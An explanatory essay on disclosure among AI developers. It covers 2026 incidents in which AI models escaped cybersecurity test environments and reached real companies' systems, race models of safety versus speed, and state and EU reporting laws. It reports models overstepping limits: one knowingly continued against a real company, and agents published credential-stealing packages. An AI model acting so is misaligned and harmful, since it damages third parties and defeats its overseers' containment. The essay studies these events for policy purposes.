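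They give a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Each country was safer if the other had the devices, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

These criteria help with the last two columns of the table but not the first, because Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left the specific benefits of each area to later work. The first criterion also combines two objections. A country may dislike a general advance in AI because the advance is dangerous, which reduces total value, or because other countries would benefit too, which does not.

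A flaw in a test environment does well on all four criteria once someone has repaired it. Telling a competitor that a test computer had an open internet connection does not make the competitor's models more capable.

### One contractor and an open connection

A flaw of this kind led to a series of incidents in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on July 23 the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. By July 24 it had found three incidents, covering six runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

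The models had been attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a piece of information hidden in a simulated network. In its instructions, Anthropic said there was no internet access, but there was. The exercises came from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities and also worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, which predated the other three. OpenAI (2026) gave its own account of an incident in Irregular's tests. The dates for Meta and Google come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*.

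| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early version of Claude Opus 4.6) | January 2026 | August | September 9 |
| Anthropic (three other Claude models) | From April 2026 | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Google (a version of Gemini) | May 2026 | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 |
| OpenAI | Date not given | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 |
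| Meta | Date not given | From Irregular, date not given | August 5 |

The four companies used the same contractor, Irregular, and their incidents had at least part of a fault in common. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all the later disclosures concerned the issue one of its customers had disclosed on July 30, which came from a single test scenario. The scenario used a made-up company whose name happened to match a real domain, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. OpenAI and Google describe the same combination. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed.

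However, a single scenario does not explain all the incidents, because Anthropic says its three July incidents each involved a different one. All of Anthropic's cases shared the fault of an open connection, but the unlucky name explains only some of them. Meta attributed the mistake to Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding with its partner.

### Could earlier sharing have prevented any of this?

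A duty to share would probably not have prevented the incidents with known dates, because it only covers what somebody knows. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and by then the incidents of January, April and May were over. Finding the problem earlier would have required a duty to look for it. If someone had read the January transcript at the time and told Irregular, the company might well have closed the connection before April, since it resolved the problem within days once it heard.

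The incidents would have been hard to find. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs of a hacking test are already full of suspicious activity. Anthropic's own review in July missed the January incident because its search left out some transcripts.

Anthropic had found its three incidents by Friday, July 24, but notified Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday, July 27. If another developer ran one of the faulty tests over that weekend, a quicker message could have prevented an incident. None of the companies has said that an incident happened that weekend, but OpenAI and Meta have not said when their models reached real systems.

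Sharing sped up the discovery of incidents that had already happened. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led to Anthropic's review, which led to Irregular's. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI also benefited from its disclosure. The two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed anything, so they could start repairs only after Anthropic told them. By the end of August, METR (2026) had made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

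Publicity does not always lead people to take enough care. On July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute began a cybersecurity evaluation in which models from OpenAI and another developer took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had switched on internet access to make the test realistic, so a warning about an accidental connection would not have helped. A warning about how models behave might have led to stricter instructions, but the Hugging Face incident had already provided one.

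Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not think public disclosure was warranted, because the model had caused no harm and stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google told the affected companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Irregular says it resolved the issue before July 30, so Google's silence after that date did not leave other customers exposed to it.

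The silence did delay a useful comparison. Google says Gemini stopped, whereas Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company and carried on. Anyone deciding how much freedom to give a model would want to know that. Findings about a model's behavior take longer to get right than facts about an open connection. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, it withdrew that view, said the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and explained that it had hurried the first analysis to disclose quickly. The early report was still accurate about the fault that Irregular's other customers needed to know about.

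### How strong is the next model?

An early sign of an unreleased model's strength is much more like a trader's secret. The launch will reveal most of it to everyone, so it is largely foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. A rival who hears early can cut prices, sign customers to long contracts or bring forward its own launch. Much of this only moves profit from one company to another, although a price cut also helps customers. (Whether it also makes rivals take more risks is a separate question.)

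But other people may be able to use the interval before release to prevent harm. Suppose a new model can find flaws in widely used software, and defenders need eight weeks to repair the important ones. Each week that attackers can use the model against unrepaired software costs society $1 million. If defenders first hear about the model on the day of its release, the loss is $8 million. If the developer warns them six weeks earlier, the loss is $2 million, so the warning is worth $6 million.

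Now suppose that a rival also hears the warning and uses the six weeks to take $20 million of profit from the developer. This is a transfer, so the warning still raises the total by $6 million, but the developer would rather say nothing. Its private interest in secrecy is therefore a poor guide to whether secrecy is socially useful. But if the warning also prompts attackers to do an extra $7 million of damage before the repairs are finished, silence is better for everyone except the rival and the attackers.

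In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that it was too capable at hacking for general release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company set up Project Glasswing with companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Members could use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Google also develops frontier models, so Anthropic evidently thought the gain to defenders was worth letting a competitor learn about its product.

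Governments also used the news. In May, the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, though the announcement later disappeared from its website. In June, as Kumari recounts, the government put export controls on two later Anthropic models, and the company had to suspend access to both until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Information that leads a government to act does not necessarily increase total value. If any defenders lost a useful tool in June, their loss has to be weighed against whatever harm the controls prevented.

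### Where the comparison with contracts breaks down

A frontier developer resembles the Schlemeyers, who sold an apartment house without mentioning the termites. It knows about defects that its customers can't see, and the customers could take precautions if they knew. Cooter and Ulen's rule that people should disclose dangers therefore applies fairly well to sales of AI models. So does the concern that a company required to publish bad results may run fewer tests.

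Kronman's argument for silence applies less easily here because a rival developer has no contract with the company that ran the test, is not negotiating one, and has made no mistake that a court could correct. The company's difficulty is that a public warning to customers also gives rivals the information for free. A court deciding between one buyer and one seller does not usually have to consider this.

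Kronman's distinction between deliberate and casual search is still useful here. Developers need many test results to build and sell a model at all, so they would go on collecting them even if they had no right to keep them secret. An expensive new evaluation method or safety technique is more like a survey for ore, and a company that has to give it away may not pay for the next one.

The public has no contract with the developer. A buyer who distrusts a silent seller can offer less, ask a question before the deal closes, as Girault did in New Orleans, or sometimes get out of the bargain afterward. Someone whose computer a model might attack can do none of these things. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public portal for health statistics on June 18, and he complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.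 Contract theory gives bystanders in this position no claim to hear sooner. But the economic case for telling bystanders is stronger than the case for telling customers, because bystanders have fewer ways to protect themselves.

Contract law also has no close equivalent of the attacker. The specialist's advice to the Schlemeyers could not have helped anyone infest another building with termites, so the court in *Obde* did not have to consider whether a warning would do more harm than good.

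In AI testing, contracts often restrict disclosure rather than require it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Irregular waited for the customers involved to comment before publishing its own account, although it was the only company that knew how their incidents were connected. Such terms are negotiable. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents that lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with the investigators.

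## Does telling rivals what your models can do make an AI race more dangerous?

A developer that learns of a rival's strong unreleased model may cut short its own safety tests to launch sooner. If that makes an accident more likely, everyone can be worse off, including people who use neither product. But a developer that learns it is far behind may stop hurrying, and one that sees its rival slow down may slow down too.

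Researchers have studied these reactions with mathematical models and with a game that people played online for small sums of money. Their work shows how rivals would behave under particular assumptions, but it doesn't measure what real AI developers do. The probabilities of disaster below follow from those assumptions and are not forecasts.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

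A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins and avoids disaster. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. So it lets the leader win as long as

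*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, and chooses

*s* = min(1, *d*/*e*)

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be about 0.2, no more than it already expects from losing (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If enmity is 1, losing is worth nothing to the other team, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. This raises the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 70 percent, even though the lead is the same.

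To find the average risk, suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *m*. When *m* is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. Small gaps between two such teams are more common than large ones, and the probability density of a gap *d* is 2(*m* − *d*)/*m*². If *m* is at least *e*, averaging the risk 1 − *d*/*e* over all gaps smaller than *e* gives

*e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²)

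For *e* = 1 and *m* = 2, this is 0.5 − 0.083, or about 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for any number of teams gives the same figure for two teams.

### When knowing less is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with a race in which each team knows only its own capability, and with one in which no team knows even its own.

When neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same safety level and each wins half the time. Suppose that *e* = 1 and *m* = 2, both teams are completely safe, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

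A team that knows its own capability can do better for itself by setting its safety level accordingly. A weak team will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking risks. With the same numbers, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2, and a team with the maximum of 2 chooses 1, which is completely safe. The stronger team still wins, so a reckless team wins only if both are weak, and the average risk is 33 percent.

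When both teams know everything, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the other team is close behind. With these numbers, the gap is small enough to cause this in three out of four races, and the average risk rises to 42 percent.

The formulas give different rankings for other values:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *m* | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each team knows its own capability | Risk if everybody knows everything |
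|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A company that tests its own models is no longer in that state, so a disclosure rule can only move it from knowing its own results to knowing everyone's. That change makes the race more dangerous in the first two rows and safer in the last two.

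The third row shows why publicity can help. When capability cannot exceed 1, a team that knows only its own capability always cuts corners, because even the strongest team can't be sure that the other is far behind. If it could see the gap, it would cut no corners in one race out of four. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know where enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot, and keeping it secret elsewhere. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach agreements.

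When every team's capability is public, each additional team also raises the risk, because another team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

### Far apart or close together

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, argue that the effect of news about a rival's capability depends on how close the rivals are. They can relax if they learn that they are far apart, because the one behind has little chance of catching up, but they cut corners to win if they learn that they are close.

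Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead is worth. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck by making the leader's chance of winning

1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores after subtracting safety, and *k* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if *k* is 1, 65 percent if *k* is 6, and 88 percent if *k* is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *k* is infinite.

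For two teams that are almost level, cutting safety by 0.01 raises the chance of winning by about *k*/4 percentage points, where *k* is the decisiveness of the race. That is 5 points if *k* is 20, but a quarter of a point if *k* is 1. Learning that a rival is close is therefore dangerous mainly in a decisive race. If luck matters a lot, close rivals have little reason to cut corners, so public information does less damage and still makes rivals who are far apart less inclined to cut them.

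Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. With these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are private or public. When the model includes luck, public information is more dangerous than private information if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below. It is still never safer for teams to know only their own capabilities than to know none at all.

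They find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted that it was. The United States rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented the rush. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, everyone could see that the two countries were close. The United States sped up its program and launched a satellite four months later.

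Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. The cases also show governments hurrying, which is not quite the same as cutting back on safety.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness in the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, and high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. Each AI model is largely a new version of the last, which suggests high decisiveness. But customers can switch to a better model next month, so a small commercial lead decides little. If developers believed that the first company to automate its own research would stay ahead permanently, they would see the race as far more decisive, and disclosure among them would be riskier.

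The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each side takes less care, because part of the benefit of its precautions goes to its rival. AI development seems closer to this case. During Irregular's tests, models from four companies reached real organizations' systems, and this didn't depend on any of the companies winning a race.

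### Watching a rival slow down

The teams in these models choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other. Real companies can watch their rivals and change course, which gives information another use. A company may be willing to slow down if it will soon find out whether its rival has done the same.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology brings more profit but also a greater risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

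If its rival has stopped, a firm gains from another month of development only while the percentage that month adds to profits is larger than the probability of disaster. If another month would raise profits by 3 percent at a 1 percent risk, the firm continues. Later, when a month adds 2 percent to profits and carries a 2 percent risk, it would rather stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because either can stop there knowing that its rival will notice and do the same.

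Even with full transparency, competing firms may go further than a monopolist would, since a rival's progress can make a firm's own progress more valuable. But if firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan) where both race forever and disaster is certain. If they learn sooner, they always stop eventually, though each would like the other to stop first. Under an additional condition, the average distance by which they overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

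Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop, whatever it saw. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race endlessly. Fudenberg and Koh found that somewhat faster news can do harm here. A firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, although still faster news makes early stopping possible again.

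### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine how this affects two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster can happen only while AI is ahead of it. The firms can avoid all risk by advancing in step with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

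Pacing is fragile if new capabilities stay hidden until release. A firm can race in secret, build a lead, and keep most of it after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

An invented example that fits the model shows how much the delay matters. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 60 percent a year and reduces its rival's at a rate of 40 percent. Safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is 12 percent a year whenever AI is ahead of safety.

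| What happens | Value of the firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms pace | 5.0 |
| Both firms race | 4.5 |
| One races in secret and its rival finds out after three months | 4.8 |
| One races in secret and its rival finds out after a year | 5.4 |

Both firms prefer pacing to an open race, but they can keep to it only if the delay is no longer than about six months. Neither firm gains by cheating when the delay is three months, but both do when it is a year.

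This limit depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk were 20 percent a year, pacing could survive a delay of almost three years, because a secret lead would be worth less. Above 30 percent it could survive any delay, and below 10 percent firms would prefer to race even if they could see everything. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so quick disclosure makes it possible for firms to hold back together but does not ensure that they will.

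Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing themselves to reveal internal progress before release. One way to do this is with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have employee-like access inside an AI company. (Whether competition law lets rivals agree on a slower pace is a separate question.)

The incidents of 2026 fit badly with the model's assumption that a new system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. If hidden systems are dangerous before deployment, other people have more reason to want early information about them than the model implies.

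The dynamic models do not refute the claim that information about capabilities can raise risk, because they concern a different situation, in which each company can respond to its rival's speed. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not respond this way, so they could use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Real companies can both respond to a rival's speed and give up safety, and the same announcement may help them check each other's restraint and also reveal how close the race is.

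### Publishing the research itself

A developer could go much further and publish the methods behind its results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three developers approaching AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable. If any of them lost control of a model, all three would lose all their future profits.

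In Gan's main calculation, racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan also set the reward for arriving early so that racing developers would choose the assumed speed. The gap therefore illustrates how the incentives work and is not an estimate of what an actual agreement would achieve.

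Developers race because each gains the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative risk, measured as a hazard, before a developer will accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because it offsets the loss from receiving profits later. A racing developer requires about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points come from ignoring the danger to the other two companies and 7.5 from the chance to take the commercial prize from them.

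Suppose that every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. They then share a single frontier, and nobody can get ahead. Each developer's research brings the same benefits and dangers to everyone, so no developer gains by going faster than the pace they would set together. In the model, full publication slows them to that pace without any agreement about speed.

Kronman worried that a duty to disclose discourages research. In Gan's model, that discouragement is useful because companies are doing capability research too fast.

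Publishing test results would not have this effect. Rivals would learn from a high score who is ahead, but not how to catch up, so the leader would still expect to win the prize. Gan's result depends on companies publishing everything a rival needs to make the same progress. Gan notes that real publication would fall short because it comes with a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read it too. Catastrophe in the model means a loss of control, so the model leaves out people who would deliberately misuse the published methods.

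### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, both participants chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2.

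A winner who had made the unsafe choice in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the version of the game. Making the unsafe choice in only half the rounds halved that risk. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

| Maximum risk to the winner | Participants | Average share of unsafe choices after round one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
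| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found almost no difference (about 0.03 standard deviations). Unsafe choices were about a third of a standard deviation more common in the 10 percent version, which they added later, than in the others. They had also expected participants' general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

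The strongest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For a participant who otherwise played unsafe 45 percent of the time, that is a rise to about 66 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove cause and effect.

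The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had played safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing unsafe in the next. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out what participants had done in round one. After a participant had played unsafe, the estimates instead linked a larger lead to more unsafe play. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

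The experiment did not test disclosure either. Every participant could see the rival's position, previous choice and accumulated risk, so the experiment had no less-informed group to compare them with. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI accident could hurt both companies and many other people. Developers with lawyers, customers and months to decide may also behave differently from strangers playing for a few pounds.

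If companies do copy each other's carelessness, however, a published safety result could influence rivals even if it didn't show who was ahead. Rivals might skip their own tests if they learned that one developer had done so, while evidence that it had tested thoroughly might reassure them that they could do the same without falling behind.

### What a leader could afford to share

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was probably beneficial. He was more worried about openness regarding source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as AI became most powerful. The leader might then have no time for any precaution that slowed it down.

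The 2013 model gives the same answer if sharing changes what the teams can do. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the leader publishes research that reduces its lead to 0.1, its safety level also falls to 0.1. If instead both teams learn a technique that halves the speed they lose to precautions, the team behind would have to cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. If the team behind had invented the technique and kept it secret, the leader would have stayed at 0.3.

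Developers may offset part of this benefit by going faster. In Gan's calculations, making safety research 25 percent more productive would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed. But they would respond by putting more computing power into capability research, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent.

A leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. In 2022 Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager proposed agreements in which a leading country shares some of its technology with one that is behind, and the recipient stops racing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, since countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

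Whether this benefits the leader depends on what the knowledge is worth to each side. Suppose again that the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. Without an agreement, the leader expects a payoff of 0.3 and the other team expects nothing. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.7, so the other team will hold back only for benefits worth at least 0.7. If each unit of benefit to the other team reduces the leader's payoff by one unit, the leader keeps 0.3, the same as without an agreement. But both teams can use the same knowledge. If sharing it reduces the leader's payoff by only 0.4, the leader keeps 0.6, the other team gets 0.7, and there is no disaster.

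The bargain therefore works best with productive information, such as how to use AI in medicine, which makes the recipient richer without taking as much from the giver. It works badly with information that helps the recipient compete in the race. If the shared knowledge also reduced the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, overtaking a completely safe leader would be worth 0.9 to the other team instead of 0.7, and the leader would have to offer more or find a way to check that the other team had stopped.

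## What must AI developers disclose today, and what may they withhold?

As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers to disclose their test results. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with largely the same wording, and the European Union has its own rules. The state laws require large developers to publish some of what they find, but let them redact trade secrets, even when other people need the information for safety.

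### Three state laws and a European one

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law deals only with catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without human oversight, or loss of control over the model.

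A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages these risks. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. For a model used only inside the company, the developer doesn't have to report publicly, but it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Rivals don't see these confidential summaries, so the law does little to shorten the delay that gives firms a reason to race in secret in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

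Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they have good reason to believe one has occurred. The regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, must approve any change to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. It can also consider adding reporting requirements without new legislation.

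Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* reports that the governor signed it on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, the act will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first such requirement in any state. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and can see whatever the developer redacted from its public documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

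Under the EU AI Act, AI developers disclose information mostly to regulators. Article 55 requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the act also requires companies to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, send the AI Office their frameworks and evaluation results. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive, so companies have less reason to redact these reports than public ones.

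| Law | What the developer publishes | What it sends to the regulator | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results for each new model | Incidents; summaries of internal-use assessments | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same, with the framework and a redacted audit report from 2028 | The same, with the redacted audit report from 2028 | 72 hours |
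| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Nothing | Serious incidents; under the code, also frameworks and evaluation results | "Without undue delay" |

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company counts as large starting at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that.

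### Attempts to replace the state laws

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without passing one of its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three attempts. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department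 and the AI company xAI.

The bill that matters most for disclosure is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released an outline in November that would instead make it a federal minimum and let stricter state laws survive. She has not released the full text. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that there was still no comprehensive federal law. The next Congress may be more sympathetic to the states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026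 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Democrats won both houses in November, though what they will do about AI is unclear.

President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody a legal right to see a test result. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the one-page document did not explain how evaluators should work.

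### Which incidents count

A 72-hour deadline helps only if the incident meets the law's definition, and many of the incidents of 2026 probably did not. All three states use the same four categories of incident. Theft of a model and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence.

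California's law probably would not have required the companies involved in the Irregular incidents to report that their models had entered real organizations' systems, because none of the companies reported that anyone was hurt. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A California executive order has now directed officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

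The European definition has a different weakness, which is that it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for AI systems built for a particular purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. LawAI argues that the attack could plausibly count only as harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice has similar wording, but neither is binding.

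OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face, but it did not report that in May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the June breach of the Australian health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

Models used only inside a company are another difficulty, because the EU act applies mainly to models on the European market. An internal OpenAI model, which the company says it never intended to release, was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9, also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

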